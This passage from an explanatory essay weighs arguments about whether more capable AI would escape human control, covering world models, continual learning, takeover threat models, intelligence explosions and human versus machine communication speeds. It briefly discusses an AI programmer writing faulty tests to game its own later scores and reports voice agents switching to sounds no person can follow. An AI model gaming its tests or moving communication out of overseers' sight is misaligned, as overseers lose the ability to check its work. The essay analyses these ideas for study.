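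LeCun wants machines to have a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how their own actions would change it. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* argues that babies learn such a model mostly by watching. They find out that unsupported things fall and that hidden things still exist. Years later they can learn to drive in about 20 hours, because they can already foresee what happens to a car that takes a bend too fast. Writers rarely state such things. LeCun also estimates that a small child has taken in more data by sight than the largest language models get from text. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about Newton's law F = ma, which people feel when they handle heavy and light objects, long before they see the equation.

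LeCun proposes a machine that learns from video and other sensory data. It would turn a scene into an abstract summary and predict the next summary rather than every pixel, since nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. This would let it ignore the leaves but keep track of a car coming round the corner. To plan, the machine would try out actions in its world model and choose those with the best predicted results.

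He has also argued in talks that models that write one token at a time will go wrong in long answers. If each token has a chance e of leading the answer astray, and nothing brings it back, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

Models can often find and correct mistakes in their own working, so the formula's assumption that an answer can't recover from an error is false. Without such recovery, a 1% chance of error per token would leave a 500-token answer correct less than 1% of the time, and the long proofs that Genewein and colleagues list would be almost impossible.

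There is also some evidence that a model can form a world model from symbols alone. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board position inside the model, and when they altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match. But Othello is far simpler than a kitchen, and a list of moves records everything that happens in a game, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of what happens.

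Machines don't have to learn from text alone. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that intelligence requires a body, and Chen responds by considering AI agents that have senses and can move. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could get more data by acting in simulations and in the real world. LeCun wants to build machines that learn this way. His argument is about which design will work, so if he is right and his design succeeds, people will lose the advantage of learning from more than text.

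He would be wrong about text if a model trained only on text could predict unfamiliar physical events as well as people do. A robot that used such a model to work reliably in strangers' homes would be even stronger evidence.

### Learning every day

A nurse who starts at a new hospital is much better at the job after six months, because she learns something on every shift. A deployed language model doesn't build up skill this way, because its weights are fixed. Cohen and colleagues see the human ability to keep learning, often from one or two examples, as a response to having little time and limited brains.

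Developers can't simply keep training a model while it works. The same weights support many skills, so changes that help with current work can damage what the network learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained for a month only on one hospital's forms might get worse at French.

The problem has partial workarounds. A model can read the hospital's handbook and last week's records before each task and learn from them in context. Chollet's definition of a skill program allows this, since a frozen program can have a working memory and adapt to new situations within its task. A model can also save notes in a file and search them later, which gives it an external memory. When developers train a new version, they can mix new material with old so the network forgets less.

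However, a model can read only a limited amount at once, and notes help only if it finds the right one when it needs it. Some of what the nurse learns, such as how a patient looks shortly before getting worse, is hard to write down. But a hospital could give one good file of notes to every copy of a model, which it can't do with the experience in a nurse's head. So the advantage of learning every day is clearest in jobs where the important lessons are local and hard to put into words.

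This argument would fail if a model with fixed weights and good notes improved as much over six months in a job as a new employee does. Engineers could also remove the weakness by finding a way to update the weights every day without losing old skills.

Fixed weights are partly a choice, though. A company can test a fixed model before release and expect the results to stay roughly valid. Solving continual learning would make machines more capable but also harder to check, because a model that changed every day could drift away from the behavior testers saw.

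## The case that greater ability does not bring control

Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that people could stay in charge even if machines overcame all these weaknesses and beat people at most intellectual work. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a single AI system will one day far outperform everyone now alive in many fields. They also expect people to use AI for war and manipulation, and note that Stalin once controlled nuclear weapons. But they doubt that AI itself would take the important decisions out of human hands.

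### What would have to be true

Humans will not have to face a dangerous AI system unaided, although people often picture loss of control as a contest between humans and AI. By the time such a system exists, people will have other powerful AI tools, which could find security holes or watch for intruders. This is why Barak and Edelman compare long-term AI, which plans over years, to people who have short-term AI.

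By their definition, an agent has a goal if pursuing it is the simplest explanation, in hindsight, of what the agent did. Chess experts often can't see why AlphaZero made a particular move, but by the end of the game they can usually see what it was for. A goal is long-term if it takes planning on the scale of a world takeover, over many years and among many other agents. Maximising next week's return on shares is a short-term goal, while maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term one. An AI with short-term goals can still act in the world, for instance by driving a car or making trades.

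Loss of control then depends on two hypotheses:

- A powerful AI with long-term goals will exist.
- In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

The takeover scenario requires an AI with long-term goals, since a system without them wouldn't be trying to take over. Barak and Edelman accept that such an AI may exist, but they doubt that only AI with long-term goals will be powerful. If AI with only short-term goals ("short-term AI") is about as useful, a country can use nothing else and lose very little. It can also use its short-term AI to defend itself against an AI with long-term goals. The country would have to choose between falling behind and relying on AI with long-term goals only if using short-term AI alone put it at a severe disadvantage.

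One defence could be formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. Such proofs are laborious to write, but Barak and Edelman think AI tools could make them far more common. They criticise safety researchers for concentrating on giving AI the right values and neglecting security measures and deterrents because those researchers assume neither would work against such a powerful AI. Better security would also protect against human criminals.

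Engineers might be able to take apart an AI system that pursues long-term goals and keep the parts that are useful for short-term tasks. Some of AlphaZero's components inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess engine with a different design, which then overtook engines of AlphaZero's kind. A powerful system could also explain its reasoning to a weaker checker, because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. It took humanity thousands of years to arrive at quantum mechanics, and undergraduates now learn it in a few terms.

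The argument's weak point is that people with short-term AI are not a single team. A hospital that never updates its software isn't protected by the excellent tools it could have bought, and an attacker needs only one such hospital. Some people would also help a long-term AI for money. So a long-term AI might do great damage or gain great influence without being more powerful than everyone else's tools combined.

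### How far ahead intelligence helps

Barak and Edelman doubt that greater ability brings control, mainly because skill matters less the further ahead one forecasts. A large computer model predicts tomorrow's rain much better than a simple rule does, but its advantage shrinks with every extra day, until the best available forecast for a given date is the average for that time of year, which anyone can look up. They think the same is largely true of economic forecasts and of the plans of companies and governments, whose results depend on large numbers of people who are hard to predict. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to focus on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not so hard that no method beats chance.

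A simplified example shows how quickly the returns can fall. Suppose a forecast starts with an error e₀, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E. It stays useful for

2 · log₂(E / e₀) days

Halving the starting error always extends the forecast by two days, so making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 20 days. The real atmosphere is probably harder to forecast, since errors grow faster in small eddies than in large storms, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. Barak and Edelman claim only that small differences at the start can lead to large ones later in companies and countries, not that these are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense.

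The difficulty of predicting the future is a good argument against elaborate plans with hundreds of branches, but gaining control may not require such plans. A ship's captain can't forecast the weather three weeks ahead, but she can carry spare fuel and change course when a storm appears. Similarly, money, computers and allies are useful in most possible futures, so an AI could collect them without knowing which one will occur. It could also make the future easier to predict, as a company does when it signs a ten-year contract for its electricity. People using AI with short-term goals can do all this too, provided they get good advice and act on it quickly enough.

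Readers who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay also objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that people can't counter, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that no such strategy exists. That asks too much of them, since they claim only that such strategies are unlikely to help much. Still, a rare exception could matter more than the usual case.

The other objection was that scientists and engineers also plan far ahead. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Many chief executives, by contrast, think mostly about the next quarter. If the best research and engineering need long plans, an AI restricted to short-term goals would be worse at both, and an AI with long-term goals would have more of an advantage than Barak and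 Edelman expect.

Barak and Edelman also imagine two ways a company might use AI at the top. In the first, an AI adviser suggests a decision and explains how it would improve something the managers can measure, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a strategy that nobody else can check. The strategy might be like a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by working through an enormous number of possible replies, so the board would have to trust the AI for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would. But boards do trust human executives whose instincts they can't check once those executives have a good record, and an AI could build one at smaller companies.

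### Are leaders unusually intelligent?

Barak and Edelman support the claim about horizons with data that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues collected on Swedish men. The scores come from tests the men took when they entered the army, and the earnings are in thousands of kronor a year.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
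| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

Barak and Edelman think that AI's main advantage will be processing a lot of information quickly, an ability that cognitive tests roughly measure in people. If this ability were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population, about three standard deviations above average. But the heads of the largest firms score lower on these tests than doctors, while earning three times as much. Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies are making a mistake and should hire cleverer executives,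 because companies that pay so much have every reason to choose well.

The figures show that high test scores aren't what gets people to the top, but they are weaker evidence about how much intelligence helps once someone is there. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, so doctors' high scores partly reflect how they got in. Boards look for experience, contacts, stamina and the ability to win people over, and some executives run a firm because they or their parents founded it. If a job requires several rare qualities, the people who get it will usually be less exceptional in any one of them than people chosen for that quality alone, even if every quality matters a great deal. The Swedish army also had psychologists interview recruits and rate their suitability for leadership, but the essay's table omits those ratings.

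Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. This might be because larger firms prefer graduates, or because intelligence helps more when there is more to manage. Either way, the rise fits poorly with the idea that intelligence hardly matters to people who plan for the long term.

A bigger problem is that the table covers only humans. The average head of a large firm scores less than one standard deviation above the average man, and an AI might differ from both by far more than they differ from each other. A courier who walked slightly faster than average probably made little difference to merchants, but the railway made an enormous difference. Returns to intelligence may flatten out before machines get far beyond us, as the weather argument suggests, but we can't tell from the Swedish scores whether they do. An AI executive would also have advantages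 that no intelligence test measures, such as being able to read every document in the company.

### What has changed since 2022

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, such as a won game, instead of showing it the right moves. In 2022 Barak and Edelman wrote that it had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, and they gave a reason to expect that it would struggle with long tasks. Suppose a reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a chance d of leading to a dead end. The system reaches the reward with probability

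(1 − d)^H

If a system has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that learns from rewards for success would therefore have very little to learn from on the longer task. AlphaZero avoided much of this difficulty because chess allows a limited number of moves and a program can return to an earlier position to try something else, whereas a company can't undo the launch of a bad product.

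The formula has the same weakness as LeCun's formula for errors in long answers, because it assumes that a system can't recover from a mistake. Its result also depends heavily on where training starts. A language model that already knows a lot about programming might hit a dead end only once in 10,000 steps, and would then finish a 1,000-step task about 90% of the time. From 2024 onwards, developers had considerable success with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer and a failed attempt does little harm. The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training for its R1 model in January 2025. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results, including the conversion of Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The claim that reinforcement learning hardly works outside games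 is therefore out of date.

But converting a program is still short-term work in Barak and Edelman's sense, even if it takes two weeks, because programmers can run the result and see whether it works. Such successes fit their prediction that AI would be most useful where people can judge the product, but don't show that an AI can run a company better than a person over ten years.

The newer training methods do more to weaken Barak and Edelman's reasons for expecting powerful AI without long-term goals. They expected developers to train such systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word, and argued that long-term goals would then have no particular reason to appear. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low score for it, and then earn high scores on everything that followed. Barak and Edelman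 say it wouldn't, because its training rewards each task separately. They make the same point about GPT-3. After ten repetitions of "blah", the next "blah" is very easy to predict, so a model with the goal of maximizing its total score might start repeating the word. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

Both examples depend on rewards that cover only a short stretch of work. When developers reward a model for a whole project with hundreds of steps, the training encourages it to give something up early to gain more later. Planning across a project is still far from planning to take over a country. But longer projects are worth more to customers, so developers have a commercial reason to keep extending the stretch of work that a reward covers. Barak and Edelman acknowledged that even training in short episodes might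 accidentally produce long-term goals. They thought preventing this would be easier than giving good values to an AI built to plan for the long term.

### From capability to power

An AI that planned better than any executive would still need someone to put it in charge of a company. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in "AI as Normal Technology", where they distinguish capability from power. They say the vague word "intelligence" hides this difference (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and supervising AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

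Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), describes a long series of slow steps between a more capable model and any effect on society. Developers build a model, and companies turn it into products. Users then have to learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws may have to change before anyone gets the full benefit. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI can't remove these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside it.

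Slow adoption by ordinary users is only modest evidence about control, because most people could ignore AI for years while a few banks, armies or AI companies gave it a lot of authority.

The best-known reply came from Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, he was surprised that they had barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, which he sees as central to the disagreement. Institutions that can cope with ten years of gradual change might not cope if AI researchers made the same changes in one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better design wouldn't overcome the outside obstacles to building and using powerful systems. They admit in a footnote that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

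The argument that outside limits hold back even a very capable AI works well for some obstacles. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever the designer of the drug. The argument is weaker where a more capable system could get around the obstacle, for example by persuading an official or finding another supplier. So how much an outside limit holds back an AI depends partly on how capable the AI is.

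Alexander also argued that people faced no evolutionary pressure to become as good as possible at modern tasks such as forecasting, so machines should have room to do much better. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because people become more capable whenever their tools, including AI, improve. Like Barak and Edelman, who make a similar comparison, they assume that people stay in charge of their tools.

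In a podcast summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Kapoor says that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have power in the real world. Critics who accept this difference between capability and power, but ask what people will choose, are harder to answer. People may well make the choices that give AI power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a newsletter essay, argues that the desire for profit and the race between the United States and China will quickly overcome the obstacles to AI's use. A company whose rivals let AI set prices and hire staff may feel it has to do the same.

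An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects to Narayanan's suggestion that AI could take over most of the decision-making of an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. When machines replaced muscles, people could move to work that used their brains, but the post questions what people will use their brains for once machines replace those too. An executive who approves a hundred AI decisions a day without understanding them can still switch the system off, but doing so may always be too damaging if nobody in the company can do the work without it.

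Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is as much a recommendation as a prediction. They think limits on AI's power should lie outside AI systems, and that keeping control of AI doesn't look especially hard even if its goals don't match ours. Their view gives governments and companies a goal, but it doesn't explain why competitors would hold back.

### Doubts about runaway growth

All these safeguards work better if people have time to use them. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses humans, would take that time away. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that supporters of the hypothesis haven't given good enough reasons to expect the growth it requires.

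The explosion usually requires more than exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time. If AI's intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take about 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Bostrom's model instead uses

rate of intelligence change = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose a system's contribution to its own improvement grows in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance falls as 1/I. A system twice as intelligent then puts in twice the effort, and each unit of improvement takes half as much, so it improves four times as fast. If no one else contributed, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time. Bostrom also counts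 a constant effort by people. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Fast growth can continue for a long time before it stops, though nobody thinks that anything real becomes infinite. Thorstad uses population growth as a comparison. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model fitted the trend with a curve that reached infinity in 2026. Growth has since slowed, and the forecasts he cites level off at around 11 billion.

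He gives five reasons to expect AI's growth to slow as well. One is that the claim that it won't slow is extraordinary and needs very strong evidence. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. A single step that nobody can speed up can hold back the whole process. Physical limits get in the way too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

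Thorstad's remaining reason is that computing power has grown much faster than what computers achieve with it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

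But whether a gain is linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and one rated 800 points above, about a hundred times as much. The odds of winning therefore grow exponentially as the rating gap grows steadily, and it isn't obvious whether ratings or odds better measure intelligence, or power.

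Thorstad also rejects an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that more intelligent designers will always build proportionally more intelligent machines. Chalmers's evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more gifted than an average person, designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. Many people were probably more intelligent than Turing and couldn't have designed a computer. Thorstad also responds to Bostrom's assumption that progress gets easier by pointing out that improving chips, at least, has taken more and more research.

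Barak and Edelman also doubted that an AI could get much better just by rewriting its own code if performance depends mainly on data and computing power. But better code has made a large difference in practice. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, which Genewein and colleagues attribute largely to many small improvements.

AI progress could accelerate even as the problems get harder, because the amount of research may grow faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes 50% more research than the last, but also lets AI do three times as much research in a month. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If each doubling instead took four times as much research as the last, progress would slow down. So the dispute depends on these two numbers, which nobody has measured well for AI research done by AI.

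Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, reply to recent sceptics and argue that an intelligence explosion deserves more serious attention than many people give it. Some researchers who take the possibility seriously still expect it to have limits. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once rounds of improvement could get no shorter. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Genewein and colleagues agree with Thorstad that the sustained growth Bostrom describes is a strong assumption. They expect growth to level off eventually but say nobody knows when. If it levels off only after AI is far ahead of people, the slowdown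 will come too late to help them keep control.

Thorstad concludes that without an intelligence explosion, it is harder to argue that one AI would get so far ahead that no rival could stop it, because competitors and governments would have time to react. Supporters of that argument would also have to explain how more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, earning money and influencing people, could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do that. However, people could lose control of important decisions without such a catastrophe or an intelligence explosion, if companies and ministries slowly handed those decisions to AI systems, one by one.

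## How wide the gaps in speed and bandwidth are

People will have less time to respond to AI if it reads, communicates and thinks much faster than they do. Its lead can be about fortyfold or many millionfold, depending on what one counts.

### How much people take in and act on

Two neuroscientists, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people act on about 10 bits of information per second. Their main example is a skilled typist who copies a handwritten page at 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. At 5 characters a word, she presses 10 keys a second. If she had 32 keys and all were equally likely, each press would carry 5 bits. But English is very predictable, and anyone who has read "thank yo" already knows the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about one bit.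 So the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

She depends on this predictability and slows down sharply when she types random letters. Most people type more slowly than she does. In the New York Times, Zimmer (2024) describes a study of 168,000 volunteers who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second.

Perhaps the typist's fingers hold her back. Zheng and Meister therefore looked for tasks that separate looking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so it takes 65 bits to identify one, and the American player Tommy Cherry took in his cube in about 5.5 seconds. That is 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement involved. The rates for other activities are similar:

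| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (record holder) | 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | 7 |
| Typing 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record holder) | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The rates in the table differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only a rough figure, but all are tiny compared with what the senses can deliver. A single cone, one of the eye's colour-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, so it can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion, divide by 10 bits per second and get a ratio of 100 million, which they call possibly the largest unexplained number in brain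 science.

The ratio depends on where one measures. The nerve from the eye to the brain has about a million fibres. If each fires 50 times a second and each spike carries 2 bits, the nerve transmits 100 million bits per second, a tenth of the figure Zheng and Meister use. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a lower estimate of 10 million bits per second, which other researchers obtained by scaling up recordings from guinea pigs.

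The ratio also compares two kinds of information. The input figure of a billion bits per second includes everything the cones can signal, such as the grain of the paper and the light from the window, while the output figure includes only the typist's choice of letters. If we counted only letters on both sides, the page would supply about 10 bits per second and she would type about 10. It is still interesting that she can ignore so much, but almost all of it is visual detail she doesn't need for typing.

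In a published comment that Xie and Alanwar summarise, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. They think this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", but told Zimmer that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

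*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) shows how much the estimate leaves out. Someone who turns one face of a Rubik's cube makes a single choice, but she also has to place her fingers, steady her grip and correct the movement by touch. Zheng and Meister count only the choice. That is reasonable for comparing a typist with a language model, which has no body to control. It would be unfair to a person in a comparison with a robot, because the robot's engineers have to supply all the computing for the grip and balance that a person manages without noticing.

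People might also learn a lot from what they see without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister doubt this, citing kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to lines that covered only about 40 degrees of orientation instead of the usual 180, and learning that takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The argument is good for simple visual statistics but less convincing for a child who gradually learns to recognise faces and accents, which vary in many more ways than the angle of a stripe.

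Much of the slowness of human thought comes from doing one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, though anyone who could examine a thousand at once would have a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. A company with enough chips can come close to this by running 1,000 copies of a model.

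People choose well which few bits to process. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister describes a driver whose eyes dart between the mirrors and the speedometer, each of which requires a different 10 bits. He suggests that the brain may need so many neurons partly to switch between such tasks within a few hundred milliseconds.

Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink, which makes brain implants, aims to solve the "bandwidth problem" between people and computers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. Implants have so far been slower. One that decodes imagined handwriting produces 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, though this is valuable to someone who can't move or speak. Jiang also expects diminishing returns from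 more electrodes, because people form new intentions slowly. But he notes that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain.

### Why estimates for speech differ

Someone narrating at a comfortable 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second by the method Zheng and Meister used for the typist. A widely quoted estimate from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) is three times higher, at about 39 bits per second on average across human languages.

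*Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), a summary by the French national research organisation CNRS, describes a study in which researchers recorded ten native speakers of each of 17 languages reading 15 short texts aloud. They calculated each language's information rate by multiplying the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable, which ranged from 5 to 8 bits. Spanish speakers, for example, put less information into each syllable but talk faster. At 5 bits a syllable, a speaker needs nearly 8 syllables a second to convey 39 bits a second, while at 8 bits about 5 are enough.

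Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, estimated a rate of only 13 bits per second from recordings of English conversations. They used a language model to estimate how likely each word was, given the previous 128 tokens, which cover more than half a minute of talk. The information in a word is then

−log₂ p(word | context)

where p is the probability of the word in that context. A word with a probability of 1 in 16 carries 4 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 2 carries a single bit. Across about 55,000 twelve-word stretches of speech, the average was 4 bits a word. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.

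Context is the main reason for the difference. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, so it carries a lot of information on its own. But in Bergey and DeDeo's example, a speaker says that people need to eat more fish because it provides healthy protein, and most listeners can guess the last word before they hear it. The speakers in Coupé's study also read prepared texts, while those in Bergey and DeDeo's chatted, and "uh", "um" and "like" made up 6% of what they said.

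Both figures can therefore be right. The higher one is closer to what speech conveys to a listener who knows the language but hasn't followed the conversation, and the lower one is closer to what it conveys to a listener who has. Bergey and DeDeo think even 13 bits per second may be too high, because listeners can also use gestures and facial expressions to guess what is coming. The figure could also be too low, if the model predicts conversation better than people do. Lawrence's embodiment factor assumes 100 bits per second and would be about eight times larger at 13.

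### What copies of a model can exchange

Machines don't have to communicate at the speed of speech. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents spoke English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no person could follow. Even that is slow compared with modern Wi-Fi, which The Transmitter puts at about 100 million bits per second. A person can send a long report over the same Wi-Fi as fast as an AI can, but a colleague then has to spend time reading it.

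Copies of a model can skip the reading, because they share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they do this. A person speaking at 39 bits per second without a break would need

10¹² bits / 39 bits per second ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 800 years

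to convey as many. At 13 bits per second it would take about 2,400 years.

However, these figures greatly overstate how much useful information the copies exchange. Most weights change very little at each step, so programs can compress the changes. In *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017), Yujun Lin and colleagues sent only the largest changes and added up the small ones until they were large enough to send. This reduced the data exchanged by a factor of 270 to 600 without making the trained networks less accurate. Their networks were much smaller than today's largest models, but similar compression would reduce the 800 years to between 16 months and three years.

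Even the compressed changes can contain more bits than the new information they convey. Each copy calculates its changes from the text it has just read and the old weights, which every copy already has, so the changes can't give the other copies more information about the world than the text contains. If 1,000 copies each read 4,000 tokens before sharing, they read 4 million tokens in total, or about 3 million words. At 5 bits a word, that is about 15 million bits, far fewer than a trillion. A person reading aloud nonstop could get through all of it in about 13 days.

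Thirteen days is still very long compared with the few seconds the copies might need. After 13 days the listener would only have heard the text, whereas each copy would have the benefit of what all the others had learned from it. So machines have a large advantage in sharing knowledge, but the trillion bits are a poor measure of it, because it comes mainly from their ability to pass on what they have already learned.

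### How fast models read and write

Copies share weight changes only during training. Once a model is in use, the relevant speed is how fast it reads and writes. A fairly ordinary commercial model writes 100 tokens a second, which is about 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. At 5 bits a word, that is 375 bits per second, nearly 40 times the fast typist's rate. Some specialised chips can run models at 1,000 tokens a second or more, which would raise the ratio to nearly 400.

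Models read faster than they write because they can process many tokens at once but have to write them one at a time. A model that takes in a 100,000-word book in ten seconds reads at 50,000 bits per second. A person reading non-fiction at 238 words a minute, a typical speed according to Xie and Alanwar, needs seven hours for the same book and takes in about 20 bits per second. The model is about 2,500 times faster, though a person looking for something specific may need only one chapter.

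These speeds can be decisive when quick reactions matter. Zheng and Meister mention that programs may play the strategy game StarCraft against people only if organisers limit them to a rate of actions that people can sustain. But speed helps only if a model can do the job or can identify which of its attempts succeeded. A model that misinterprets a contract will still do so at 50,000 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also say that machines will clearly excel at any task people do, simply because computing power doubles every two years, but that conclusion doesn't follow from faster computing alone.

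### Neurons, transistors and thoughts

Comparing the parts of brains and computers gives by far the largest ratio, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Yudkowsky and Soares's lower figure of 10,000 allows a thousand switches for each spike, an allowance they call very generous on the website of If Anyone Builds It. But this covers only representing a spike and its effects, not the calculation that determines whether the neuron fires. They acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how much computing that calculation takes, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand more switches in a row.

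Today's models produce tokens far more slowly than transistors switch. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 10 milliseconds per token, which is also the time between spikes in a neuron firing 100 times a second. In that time, a transistor that switches 2 billion times a second could switch 20 million times.

The chips use most of this speed to produce each token. They have to carry out a long series of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before, and they have to fetch the model's weights from memory. If a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, and a chip can fetch 5 trillion bytes a second, fetching them all takes 20 milliseconds. Engineers can divide the weights among several chips, but then the chips have to wait for each other's results.

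Brains make up for slow parts by using many of them at once. A person can recognise an object in about half a second, which is time for only about 50 spikes in a row from a neuron firing 100 times a second. The brain therefore can't be recognising the object through a sequence of millions of steps. Comparing how fast single parts switch is a poor way to judge how long the whole task takes.

A token isn't equivalent to a thought either, so the fairest way to compare speed is to measure how long a model and a person take to finish the same job equally well. Suppose a model writes 30,000 tokens of working to solve a mathematical problem, which takes five minutes at 100 tokens a second. A mathematician who solves it in 50 minutes is ten times slower, not millions of times. If the model usually needs four attempts, she is only 2.5 times slower. If the model can't solve the problem at all, its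 speed is irrelevant. The gap will therefore vary a lot from job to job.

Better hardware could make models much faster than 100 tokens a second, which is not a fundamental limit. Yudkowsky and Soares's ratio is therefore relevant to what machines might eventually do, but it is unsuitable for estimating how quickly a current model could carry out a plan.

### From fast thinking to finished work

Even if an AI really thought 50 times faster than people, it wouldn't finish projects 50 times sooner. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If thinking takes up a fraction p of a project and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

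1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

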